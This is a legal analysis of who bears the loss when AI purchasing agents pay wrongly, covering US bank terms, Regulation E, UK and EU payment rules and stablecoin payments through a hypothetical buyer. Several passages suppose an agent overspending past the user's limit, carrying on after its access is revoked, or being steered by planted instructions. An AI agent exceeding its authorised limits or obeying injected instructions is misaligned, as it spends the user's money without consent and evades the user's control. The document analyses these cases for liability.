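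The banks are also building their own AI tools, and Citi's new section doesn't apply to those Citi provides. Security is a good reason to keep strangers' software out of accounts, but banks also have a financial reason. Colliander notes that agents that move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest would raise the cost of deposits for banks.

### The terms at Wells Fargo and Citi

Under the changes summarized in Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat a request made through an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer, who is responsible for managing the tool's access. The bank can also restrict or block tools. Anyone who kept using its online services after November 24 accepted the new agreement.

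The agreement itself is stricter than the summary, judging by the passages from Section 15 quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026). An agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't verify them, and it doesn't review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated an agent with planted instructions. Customers must revoke an agent's permission in time, keep proof that they did and produce it if the bank asks. They remain responsible until the bank has been told. All of this is "subject to applicable law or regulation", which is an important qualification.

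Wells Fargo already had similar terms for people. Under the May version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers are responsible for everything their human delegates do, including transactions the customer did not want, unless the law prohibits this. But each delegate has a separate username, and the bank offers tools for limiting what a delegate can do. By contrast, an AI agent that logs in with Maya's password looks like Maya to the bank. A Wells Fargo spokesperson said the bank demands proof because customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside its systems, so it can't always see when they do.

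Citi (2026) goes further on leaked logins. If a customer gives login details to an outside agent and they leak, Citi will treat whatever anyone does with them as authorized by the customer. It also disclaims any duty to investigate an agent's actions, even when they contradict the customer's instructions. Citi makes an exception for applicable law in its sentence on misread instructions, unintended actions and overspending, but not in its sentence on leaked logins.

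These terms may not apply to Maya's purchase. Citi's section covers agents that use accounts or services through Citi's website or app. If Maya had typed her card number into her buying agent, the agent would have paid Larkfield without using either, so she could argue that the section doesn't apply. It would apply if the agent had logged in to her bank account and sent Larkfield $240 by transfer.

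Card agreements have clauses on delegation. In the agreement for its L.L.Bean store card, Citibank makes cardholders pay for transactions by "other people" whom they let use the account. It is unclear whether software counts as "other people", just as it is unclear whether it counts as a "person" under the federal card rules.

### Rights that a bank's contract can't remove

Under section 1693l of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, an agreement between a consumer and any other person can add to the consumer's rights under the Act but cannot waive them, except to settle a dispute that has already arisen. Consumers would therefore have these rights even without the bank's reservation about applicable law.

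The banks could argue that their terms don't waive anything, because the Act protects customers against unauthorized transfers and the customer has agreed to treat every transfer by an agent as authorized. This argument seems weak. A transfer is unauthorized under the Act if the person who made it had no *actual* authority, and actual authority depends on what Maya told her agent. The clause in her contract is a statement to the bank, so at most it could create apparent authority, which is not enough under Regulation E. And if a bank could define authorization however it liked, it could define every theft as authorized, and the ban on waivers would be pointless.

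In 2021 guidance on a very similar question, the CFPB considered a bank whose agreement removed Regulation E's protection from customers who had shared account information with a third party. It concluded that the waiver ban prevented the bank from relying on that clause.

Citi's term on leaked logins has the same defect. If a thief gets Maya's password from her agent and empties her account, the transfer is unauthorized because she never gave the thief access, so the statutory limits on her liability apply. Citi also cannot excuse itself from investigating, because Regulation E requires a bank to investigate an error that a customer reports in time.

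Wells Fargo's terms on revocation are partly sound, since Regulation E also makes the customer responsible until the bank has notice. The demand for evidence is less sound, because the bank has to prove authorization. A consumer who notified the bank by phone shouldn't lose a refund because she has no screenshot of the agent's settings, though it would be wise to keep one.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer quoted by Colliander, asks what happens if a customer properly revokes an agent's access but the agent carries on by itself. If Maya had told her bank she was revoking access, it would be hard to call the later transfers authorized, whatever the contract said. If she had told only the provider, the bank would have the better argument, and she would have to claim from the provider.

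| Loss from a consumer's bank account | Can the contract leave it with the customer? |
|---|---|
| The agent overspends while it has permission | Probably, because the law seems to leave it there already |
| The agent keeps paying after the customer has told the bank to stop it | No |
| A thief uses a login that leaked from the agent | No, beyond the statutory limits |
| The seller lied about what it was selling | Yes, because Regulation E gives no refund for this |

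None of this affects Maya's best claim, which disputes a credit card charge for a service that wasn't delivered as agreed. That claim assumes she authorized the payment, so it doesn't matter if the bank treats her agent's order as her own. Federal law, not the online banking agreement, requires the issuer to handle such disputes.

A contract can put much more of the loss on a business, because the Act covers only consumers. But under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank generally cannot use a contract to make a business bear the loss from an unauthorized order that the bank accepted without following a commercially reasonable security procedure. Citi's customers acknowledge in the agreement that its procedures are reasonable, though under Article 4A a court decides that as a question of law. Citi also warns that a transfer can be final even if the account number doesn't belong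 to the named recipient, so a business whose agent copied an impostor's account number could lose the money.

### Enforcing those rights

A void clause can still deter customers from seeking refunds if they believe it. A customer who reads that she is responsible for her agent's mistakes may never report a theft that the bank would have had to refund.

The Act makes it worthwhile to sue over small amounts, because a consumer who wins can recover the loss, between $100 and $1,000 in additional damages, and reasonable lawyers' fees. But Wells Fargo's May agreement requires arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions. In *Johnson v. West Suburban Bank* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Act doesn't prevent a bank from requiring individual arbitration. Maya would keep her rights under the Act, but she would have to persuade an arbitrator, and the decision would probably not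 help anyone else.

Regulators can challenge a bank's practice as unfair under federal law if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Banks can plausibly argue that the injury is avoidable, since nobody has to give a password to an AI agent. They can also say they can't judge an agent they didn't choose. A term that only repeats the statute is therefore hard to call unfair.

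A term that claims more than the statute allows looks more like deception, because it misleads customers about their rights. The CFPB took this view in a 2024 circular on unenforceable contract terms, and it did not think a general phrase such as "except where unenforceable" cured the problem. It withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with many other guidance documents. The statute hasn't changed, but banks have less reason to expect the bureau to act on it.

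### The California inquiry

States may be more active. On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described regulators' growing interest in the new terms. A day later, PYMNTS reported that California was examining whether major US banks' liability terms unfairly shifted losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts. The inquiry is not a finding that any bank has broken the law.

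California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the law to sue over a bank's alleged breach of a federal statute that gave them no right to sue directly. Customers might be able to sue in the same way over a clause that violates the federal waiver ban.

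The state has limited power over the largest of these banks, though, because they have federal charters. Under *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association*, a 2009 decision of the US Supreme Court, a state attorney general can sue a national bank to enforce state law but can't inspect the bank as a supervisor would. Federal law also overrides state law that significantly interferes with a national bank's powers. A lawsuit to stop banks from enforcing void clauses would probably survive a challenge on that ground, but a state rule requiring banks to refund every mistake by an AI agent would be much less likely to.

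### Terms that give the user more than the law

Contracts can also favor the user, and for debit cards the card networks' rules are more useful than the statute. If Maya paid Larkfield with a Visa debit card, Regulation E gives her no remedy for the false promise of certification, but Visa's dispute rules include a category for services that differ from their description. The cardholder must normally try to resolve the problem with the merchant first, and the bank generally has 120 days to start the dispute.

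Visa and Mastercard also promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorized transactions. Mastercard's promise applies only if the cardholder took reasonable care of the card and promptly reported its loss, and both networks exclude some commercial and prepaid cards. These promises can save a debit card customer up to $500, which the customer may otherwise owe under Regulation E after reporting a theft too late. But they do not determine whether the $340 payment was unauthorized.

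Networks have separate rules for companies that offer agent payments. Visa requires them to verify the user's instructions and enforce the user's limits. These rules bind the companies in the network, not Maya, so she probably couldn't sue to enforce them, but her issuer could still use them. If the provider had ignored her $300 limit, the issuer would have a reason to seek the money from the provider's side of the network, and therefore a reason to be more generous with her.

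American Express offers purchase protection for transactions by AI agents. Such a benefit could pay for an agent's own mistake, the loss that Regulations E and Z leave with the user, but only within the issuer's conditions. For example, an issuer can limit the benefit to agents it has registered or to a fixed amount per purchase.

### What the provider's terms exclude

Maya's obvious claim is against the provider if the buying agent misread an honest profile or ignored the $300 limit. The outcome depends mostly on her contract with the provider, which the provider wrote.

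Software companies typically supply their products "as is", which excludes the warranties that the law would otherwise imply, and then cap any remaining liability. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024 used a common cap, the greater of $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. A customer who paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover up to $240, which is also the price of Maya's translation. For ordinary purchases, the cap may matter less than the exclusion, because the cap only matters if Maya has a claim that the "as is" term doesn't rule out.

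Users of ChatGPT Wallet approve each purchase, so OpenAI can answer most complaints about overspending by saying that the user accepted the amount. It could not say this if users let their agents buy without asking.

Several claims can survive a disclaimer:

- **A specific promise.** If the provider advertised that its agent never spends more than the user's limit, a general disclaimer may not cancel that promise. Courts try to read the two together, and where they can't, they often enforce the promise. A clause that makes the written terms the entire agreement would weaken Maya's position.
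- **Fraud and deliberate harm.** California's Civil Code voids contract terms that excuse a party from its own fraud or willful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied this to caps on damages as well. But the court allowed parties to limit liability for a plain breach of contract, even a deliberate one.
- **Consumer protection statutes.** A provider that misleads users about its agent can be liable under state laws against deceptive practices, and some of those laws prohibit waivers.
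- **Federal payment rights.** The ban in section 1693l covers agreements with "any other person", so a provider can't make users waive the Act's protections any more than a bank can.

Under Regulation E, a company that doesn't hold a consumer's account but issues a card, code or other means of access to it takes on most of a bank's duties if it has no agreement with the consumer's bank about that access. Those duties include investigating errors. If an agent uses Maya's existing password, its provider probably isn't covered, because the provider hasn't issued anything. A provider that gave her a new wallet login for drawing money from her bank account might be. Even then, she would have to show an unauthorized transfer or another error listed in the regulation, and a misread offer is neither.

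### Why product liability seldom covers lost money

Product liability probably won't let Maya avoid the contract's terms. A manufacturer usually can't disclaim responsibility for injuries that a defective product causes, but Maya lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, someone whose only loss is financial generally has to rely on contract law rather than on negligence or product liability.

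The US Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Defective turbines had damaged only themselves, and the court refused to let the companies that chartered the ships recover repair costs and lost income. When a product fails to work, the buyer doesn't get what they expected, but buyers and sellers can bargain over that risk in advance through warranties and price. Bargaining is a poor substitute for a legal duty when a person's safety is at stake.

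That reasoning fits commercial shipping better than it fits a consumer who clicks "I agree". Maya couldn't have negotiated a warranty with the provider. But many states apply the rule to consumers. In *Seely v. White Motor Company* (1965), a California man bought a truck that bounced violently. He recovered his payments and lost profits because the maker had given an express warranty. The court reasoned that strict product liability would not have covered those losses.

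Treating AI as a product wouldn't solve this. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but that lawsuit was about a teenager's death, and an agent that buys the wrong translation hasn't injured anyone or damaged property.

The rule has exceptions. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier had falsely certified that its helicopter parts met the required specification. The California Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim for purely financial losses but kept the ruling narrow. A provider that knowingly gave users false test results about its spending controls would be in a similar position. The rule may also not apply if the provider is Maya's legal agent, because courts often treat a breach of an agent's duty of loyalty as separate from a breach of contract.

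### California's AB 316

In California, a provider can't defend itself by arguing that nobody told the software to do what it did. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The statute removes one defense but creates no new claim, so Maya still has to get past the disclaimer and the economic loss rule. The provider can also argue that its software didn't cause the loss, that the loss wasn't foreseeable, or that Maya was partly at fault for giving a vague instruction.

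AB 316 may be more useful against Larkfield. As the operator, Larkfield *used* an AI system, so it couldn't defend itself by arguing that its selling agent had invented the certified translator on its own. The word "used" could also cover Maya, in which case she couldn't blame her buying agent's autonomy if it harmed someone.

### PNC's case against the developers

Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, thinks AI developers should pay when their agents cause bad transactions. According to The Korea Daily, he argues that technology companies are used to releasing products early and fixing them later, which doesn't work when the product moves people's money.

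Providers can answer that they don't hold the money and that the user decides how much freedom the agent gets. The law firm FBT Gibbons expects AI platforms to point to the user's own settings in such disputes. This is a reasonable answer to Maya's original complaint, where Larkfield lied. It's a poor answer for the $340 payment, because ordinary software can reliably compare two numbers, and only the provider could have built that check into the agent.

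PNC's terms can't make developers pay, as Demchak wants, because they bind PNC's customers and not the developers. A bank would need contracts with the developers themselves. Banks have some leverage to get those contracts because they control access to the accounts. According to Faisal, Wells Fargo has reserved the right to require customers to register their AI agents. A bank that keeps such a register could admit only agents whose developers accept part of the loss.

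## How do British and European rules divide the loss?

In Britain and the European Union, a bank's duty to refund a payment depends mainly on whether the customer consented to it. Neither has the express American exception for customers who give a card to someone who then overspends, so Maya has a better argument for a refund of the payment above her limit. British law also makes credit card lenders liable for a seller's false promises, whereas EU law mostly leaves buyers to pursue the seller or ask for a chargeback. The examples below put Maya in Britain and then in the EU, with the same figures in pounds or euros.

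### Is a standing instruction consent to each payment?

The main British rules are in *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, which implemented an EU directive before Brexit. Under regulation 67, a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer must give that consent in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank.

A standing instruction can therefore be consent to later payments, but it's harder to say which payments it covers. Maya told her agent to spend at most £300, so in any ordinary sense she did not consent to a £340 payment. Her bank would answer that it never saw the instruction, and that the agent completed the agreed procedure by entering her card details.

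The wording of regulation 67 favors Maya, because it requires the procedure in addition to consent. But agency law may help the bank. In disputes over cards lent to relatives, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints against banks, has sometimes treated a payment as authorized because the relative had apparent authority. It is unclear whether the Ombudsman would do the same for software.

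Malcolm Dowden, an AI law specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, also sees this as the core issue. He expects disputes to depend on how the rules on consent interact with the issuer's terms and with the rules on liability for unauthorized payments. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) recommends turning consent into limits that a system can apply, much as a signed mandate does. Ashfords thinks users would not trust agents if they had to bear every loss the settings technically allowed, and that providers could not afford to bear every unexpected loss.

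### Proof and refunds in Britain

If Maya denies having authorized a payment, regulation 75 requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated, correctly recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, a record that someone used her card or login does not necessarily prove that she authorized the payment.

Under regulation 76, the bank must refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports that suspicion to the authorities. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

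Regulation 77 lets the bank keep up to £35 if the loss came from a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. A customer who was grossly negligent with the card or login may have to bear the whole loss. But neither rule applies to most online card purchases, unless the customer acted fraudulently. So if the £340 payment was unauthorized, Maya should get all of it back, even if she was careless to trust that agent.

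Unlike American law, British law also does not require that the customer received no benefit, though Larkfield might still claim from her the value of a translation she used.

Under a separate rule for credit cards in the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the cardholder is not liable for use by "another person" who is neither acting as her agent nor treated as one. As in American law, this raises the questions of whether software is a person and whether it had apparent authority.

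### Does fraud reimbursement cover a deceived agent?

A customer who is tricked into sending a bank transfer has still authorized it. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a couple had sent £700,000 to fraudsters abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's clear instructions, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into giving them.

Britain has a separate scheme for this kind of loss, known as authorized push payment (APP) fraud. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, the victim's bank must normally reimburse them within five business days, and the bank that received the money pays half. The scheme protects consumers, very small businesses and small charities.

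The limits are important for a purchase like Maya's:

- **Amount:** The maximum is £85,000 per claim. The bank may deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable, so a £240 claim might produce only £140 and a £90 claim nothing.
- **Payment method:** The scheme covers transfers between UK accounts through the Faster Payments and CHAPS systems. It excludes cards, stablecoins and international transfers.
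- **Conduct:** The bank can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or, unless the customer was vulnerable, was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning.
- **Ordinary disputes:** A complaint that a legitimate supplier did poor work is a private dispute, not fraud.

The last exclusion could apply to the original purchase. If Larkfield never had a certified translator and meant to deceive its customers, the scheme covers Maya's payment. If it normally uses certified translators but forgot to assign one, she has only a complaint about a breach of contract.

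The scheme's definition is written for cases where a fraudster deceived "a consumer" into transferring money. In the impostor case, the fraudster deceived Maya's agent, and she may never have seen the profile, so a bank could argue that no consumer was deceived. That argument is awkward for a bank that also treats the agent's payment as Maya's own, because if the software was her tool when it paid, it was presumably also her tool when it read the false profile. English courts accept that a person can commit fraud by lying to a computer, so the scheme should probably cover her.

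Warnings are harder to deal with. Many British banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the recipient's account. If the agent pays despite a mismatch warning, the bank might call that gross negligence. Maya could reply that the warning never reached her. The outcome might depend on whether the provider designed the agent to pass such warnings on.

The law firm Freshfields (2026) suggests that the treatment of APP fraud might indicate how regulators will deal with agents that exceed spending limits or take part in fraudulent payments. This analogy fits the impostor case well but is weaker for the £340 payment, because nobody committed fraud and the receiving bank may have no wrongdoing to detect.

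### Section 75 and the credit card lender

Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act gives a buyer who pays by credit card the same claim against the lender that she has against the supplier for misrepresentation or breach of contract. The lender is liable even if it did nothing wrong. The item must have a cash price of more than £100 and no more than £30,000.

Maya's £240 translation qualifies. The limits apply to the price of a single item, so Larkfield could complicate her claim by listing the translation as separate documents at £80 each. The very small payments agents most often make today would not qualify.

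Maya still needs a valid claim against Larkfield. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader's statement about its service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. Larkfield could object that only Maya's agent took its card into account. But Maya asked for a certified translator before the search began, and it would be strange to attribute the agent's decision to her without also attributing the information the agent relied on.

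Section 75 is broader than the American right to raise claims against a card issuer. Maya can use it even after paying her bill, and she can also claim further losses, such as the extra £50 that a genuine certified translation costs elsewhere. In *Office of Fair Trading v Lloyds TSB* (2007), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that section 75 also applies to purchases abroad.

But the claim may fail because of how the agent pays. The law requires a link between the lender, the cardholder and the supplier. If the provider buys from Larkfield in its own name and then charges Maya's card, the provider may be the only supplier the card paid. She could also lose the link by using her credit card to top up a wallet that the agent later pays from.

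### The Treasury's consultation

The UK Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 14, 2026) describes the 2017 regulations as "designed before the development of AI". In Question 15, the Treasury asks how payment regulation should adapt to agents, and gives authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments as examples of what might need updating.

The consultation contains no proposal on who should pay when an agent overspends or misreads an offer. It repeats a commitment to revoke the detailed rules on customer authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, can write more flexible ones. More flexible rules could make it easier for an agent to pay without its user present, but the user would have fewer chances to notice a wrong price.

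The consultation was due to close in October, according to MLex's *UK payment services and electronic money regime set to be modernized* (2026). The government intends to explain afterwards how it will implement the reforms.

### The EU rules now in force

The British regulations are based on the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, so the two sets of rules on consent, proof and next-day refunds are nearly the same. Under PSD2, the customer bears at most €50 of a loss from a stolen card or login, unless the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that there is no special regime for payments by agents.

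PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the authentication must be linked to the exact amount and payee.

If Maya approves €340 to Larkfield on her phone, she will find it hard to say later that she never consented. Strong authentication prevents many overspending disputes, but it also prevents an agent from shopping alone. Some payments are exempt, including some under €30. A customer can also authenticate once and let a particular merchant collect later payments. That arrangement suits a subscription better than Maya's purchase, because she doesn't know which translator her agent will choose.

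If a merchant does collect €340 under such an arrangement, Maya may also have a right to a refund. PSD2 entitles a payer to a full refund of an *authorized* payment collected by or through the payee if the authorization did not state the exact amount and the payment was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to ask. Britain has the same rule.

Maya's €300 limit is good evidence of what she expected. The bank could reply that the right does not apply because her agent approved the exact figure of €340 at checkout. But that argument holds only if the agent's approval counts as hers. If it does not, she can argue that the payment was unauthorized.

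The agent's provider may bear part of the loss if the agent pays by bank transfer. Companies that start transfers from other people's bank accounts generally need a license as payment initiation service providers, and the law firm Ashurst asks whether providers of AI agents would need one. If Maya's provider had a license, her bank would refund an unauthorized payment first and then recover the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. Her refund would not depend on the provider's disclaimers.

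### The new Payment Services Regulation

The EU is about to replace much of PSD2 with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29. As of November 2, the European Parliament still had to vote, so the regulation was not yet law.

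In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, the consultancy Sopra Steria expected most of the rules to apply in the first half of 2028, 21 months after the regulation enters into force. That date now looks too early, because the regulation would have had to enter into force by the end of September 2026 to meet it.

The final compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), makes several changes that would affect Maya:

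| Issue | PSD2 | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The bank must prove that the payment was authenticated | The bank must prove that the customer authorized it |
| Payments by others | A payment without consent is unauthorized | Adds that a payment is unauthorized if a third party started or changed it without the user's consent |
| Spending limits | The bank and customer may agree on them | The bank must offer them and refuse orders that exceed them |
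| Impersonation of the customer's bank | No specific refund | Full refund for consumers, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |
| Fraud monitoring | No automatic refund if a bank fails to monitor | Refund if the payer's bank can't show that both banks monitored the payment |
| Deadline for reporting | 13 months | 18 months |

The regulation's provisions on consent, liability and authentication do not mention AI agents. A guest article for the British Retail Consortium, *PSD3 agentic commerce and the new frontier of payment risk*, argues that the reform still assumes a human started the purchase. This is a fair criticism of the authentication rules, but some of the other changes could work well for agents.

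The spending limit is probably the most useful. Maya could set a €300 limit on the card her agent uses, and the bank would have to refuse a €340 payment. By default, a remote request to raise the limit would take effect only after four hours, which would give her time to notice if someone had hijacked the agent and made the request.

The rule on third parties would help Maya if an attacker made the agent send €2,000 to a stranger. It might also cover the €340 payment if a court regarded the provider as a third party acting without her consent. That reading is less natural, because she did ask the provider's software to buy a translation.

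The new refund for impersonation would not help in her example, because the impostor posed as a translation business, not her bank. The drafters thought refunding every fraudulent payment would be too expensive for banks, and worried that it would make customers less careful.

### Model rules for digital assistants

The regulation covers the relationship between Maya and her bank. Contract law determines whether she owes Larkfield the price. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, addresses this question in non-binding model rules, which its fellows adopted in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025).

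An assistant's act normally counts as the consumer's, but Article 22 limits this rule for acts the consumer could not reasonably expect. A €340 purchase despite an explicit €300 limit seems a clear example. Acting on a misread offer is a less clear case, because a consumer may have to expect some mistakes from the software.

The European Law Institute explains that Article 6 also requires the supplier to keep the consumer in control. The assistant can ask for confirmation before it buys or give the consumer a chance to object, or the supplier can let consumers opt out entirely. A consumer who confirmed the €340 purchase would struggle to argue that it was unexpected.

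The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers suppliers' liability to third parties. If the purchase does not count as Maya's and Larkfield acted honestly, the rules could let Larkfield recover its loss from the provider, which was better placed to prevent the mistake.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software in products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, would not help Maya recover her money. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for a purely financial loss such as the price of a useless translation.

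### The right to cancel

Consumers in Britain and the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. US federal law has no general equivalent. For a service, the right ends once the seller has finished the work, but only if the consumer expressly asked for an early start and acknowledged that the right would end.

When Maya's agent buys a translation that arrives four minutes later, it may have ticked a box asking for the work to start before the cancellation period ends. It is uncertain whether that counts as Maya's own express request, since the requirement is meant to make a person think before giving up a right. If Larkfield never asked for such a request, she can cancel and probably owes nothing, even for a finished translation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a householder could withdraw and owed nothing after an electrician completed the work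 without telling him about that right.

### The five purchases in Britain and the EU

The table shows what Maya could probably recover from her bank or card lender under the rules now in force. It leaves out chargebacks and cancellation and assumes that British transfers go to a UK account. In the planted-instructions case, she received an uncertified translation.

| What went wrong | British credit card | British bank transfer | EU card or bank transfer |
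|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield falsely promised a certified translator | £240 and further losses | £140 to £240 if it was fraud, otherwise £0 | €0 |
| The agent paid 340 despite the limit of 300 | £340 if unauthorized, otherwise £0 | £340 if unauthorized, otherwise £0 | €340 if unauthorized, otherwise €0 |
| An impostor took 240 and delivered nothing | £240 and further losses | Probably £140 to £240 | Probably €0 |
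| Planted instructions steered the agent | £240 and further losses | Probably £140 to £240 if it was fraud | Probably €0 |
| The agent misread an honest offer and paid 240 | £0 | £0 | €0 |

A British credit card gives at least as much protection against a false promise as an American one. Maya would have less protection in the EU, where the law holds lenders responsible for sellers mainly when the credit was for one specific purchase. An ordinary credit card doesn't fit that description, so she would have to rely on a chargeback.

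British and EU law differ most from American law on the £340 payment. In the United States, Maya probably gets nothing back because she gave the agent her card. In Britain and the EU, she has a plausible claim to the whole amount, though no known decision has applied these rules to an AI agent.

The rules for payments to impostors differ mainly for bank transfers. In Britain, many fraud victims who authorized the payment themselves are reimbursed, while American law and PSD2 generally do not require reimbursement.

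None of the three systems makes a bank pay for a misread offer. In Britain and the EU, though, Maya might be able to cancel the purchase, and she would have a better claim against the provider. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act, a company that supplies a service to a consumer cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill, so an "as is" clause would not defeat her claim. EU law similarly prevents suppliers of digital services from contracting out of the required quality, but it leaves damages to each member state. Maya would still have to show that the misreading was more than the occasional mistake that even a carefully built agent makes.

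## What remedy is left after a stablecoin payment?

If Maya's agent paid Larkfield in stablecoin, she usually has no remedy except a claim against Larkfield. There is no card issuer with which she can dispute the payment, and the blockchain has no procedure for reversing it. She is better off if her agent paid through an arrangement such as escrow, in which a third party holds the money until Larkfield has done the work.

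### How an x402 payment becomes final

A facilitator is the payment service that submits an x402 payment for the seller. The table follows the process in the *x402 Specification v2*.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment request | Larkfield's server replies "Payment Required" with an amount, a token and an address | Maya, if her wallet asks for her approval |
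| Signature | The wallet signs an authorization to transfer that amount to that address, with an expiry time and a number that works only once | The wallet's software, or the company that runs it, by refusing to sign |
| Submission | The facilitator checks the authorization and sends it to the blockchain | The facilitator, by declining; Maya, if she cancels the authorization or empties the wallet first |
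| Settlement | The blockchain moves the tokens | Nobody can reverse it, but Larkfield can send money back and the token's issuer can freeze the tokens |

Maya would have to act very quickly, because the specification's sample authorization lasts 65 seconds and Coinbase's *FAQ* puts settlement at about one second. A facilitator's refusal might not help either, since Larkfield could submit the same authorization through another facilitator.

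The facilitator compares the payment with Larkfield's request, not with Maya's instructions, so a $340 payment passes if Larkfield asked for $340. The facilitator also checks the wallet's balance, so the payment would have failed if Maya had put only $300 in the wallet. A small balance is therefore a crude but dependable spending limit. Other controls can have gaps, and InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that the spending controls in Cloudflare's new wallet limit single payments but not a series of them.

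Cloudflare explains that the facilitator never holds the money, so it has nothing to return after settlement. Coinbase calls these payments irreversible and describes a refund as a new transfer from the seller. The competing Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) also leaves refunds to the seller, according to MPP's *Refunds*.

### What a freeze is worth

Almost all x402 payments use USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the American company Circle. Circle can block an address, which freezes the USDC held there. Under its policy, it does this to comply with the law or protect the USDC network, not to settle disputes between buyers and sellers.

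Even after a freeze, Maya would need Larkfield's cooperation or a legal order to get the money back, and a lawyer would cost far more than $240. Freezing is more useful after a large theft, when the police or a court can act before the thief exchanges the tokens. If Larkfield's address belongs to an account at a crypto exchange, the exchange may also be able to block withdrawals and identify the owner.

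### Does Regulation E cover stablecoin wallets?

Regulation E applies only to transfers of "funds", a word the underlying statute doesn't define. The main decisions come from one federal trial court in New York and concern Uphold, a company that holds crypto-assets for customers.

In *Rider v. Uphold* (February 2023), the court held that cryptocurrencies are funds. The court also treated Uphold as a financial institution because the company held a consumer's account, as JD Supra reports. But in *Yuille v. Uphold* (August 2023), the court found that the customer had no "account" under the statute, because he had opened it mainly to invest rather than for personal, family or household purposes (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Conflicting Opinions* (2023)). The judge therefore didn't have to decide whether crypto-assets were funds. Twelve days later, another judge gave a very different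 answer in *Nero v. Uphold*, according to Dilendorf's *EFTA & Crypto After Uphold*.

Maya has a better argument than the customer in *Yuille* because she put money in her wallet to buy a translation for herself. A stablecoin also resembles ordinary money more closely than most crypto-assets do. But she still needs a financial institution to claim against. A company that holds the tokens for her may qualify as one. If she controls the wallet's private key herself, there may be no such institution.

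The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers Through Accounts*, proposed in January 2025, would have settled in consumers' favor whether stablecoins count as funds. It interpreted funds to include assets that people use as a medium of exchange or can readily convert into cash, and it named stablecoins (Schulte's *CFPB Proposes Clarifications to the Scope of Regulation E*). The bureau withdrew the proposal that May (PolicyRisk's *CFPB Withdraws Proposed EFT Rule*). The withdrawal didn't change the statute or overrule *Rider*, so the question remains open.

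Even a favorable answer would help Maya only if someone stole her tokens. Dynamis LLP's *The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (“EFTA”) and Crypto* lists authorization among the four factors that decide such cases, and Maya's agent had her permission to spend $240. She would recover nothing under Regulation E for Larkfield's false promise, and probably nothing for the $340 payment, just as with a debit card.

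### The GENIUS Act and UCC Article 12

The GENIUS Act, the federal stablecoin law that Congress passed in July 2025, gives buyers no right to correct a payment error or dispute a purchase. It mainly ensures that a stablecoin is worth a dollar. Issuers must hold reserves, publish a redemption policy and be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens. Once Maya has paid, she can't redeem the tokens for dollars, because Larkfield has them.

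Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted, covers who owns a digital asset after it changes hands. Someone who gains control of a token takes it free of other people's property claims if they gave value for it, acted in good faith and had no notice of those claims. Suppose Larkfield uses Maya's USDC to pay an innocent web-hosting company. The hosting company keeps the tokens, even if Larkfield's fraud would have entitled Maya to recover them from Larkfield. She can still sue Larkfield for money.

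### E-money tokens in the EU

The EU treats a stablecoin tied to one official currency as an e-money token, which counts as electronic money. In June 2025, the European Banking Authority concluded that a company provides a payment service if it transfers such tokens for customers or holds them in a wallet that customers can use to pay other people. Companies had until March 2, 2026, to get the necessary license.

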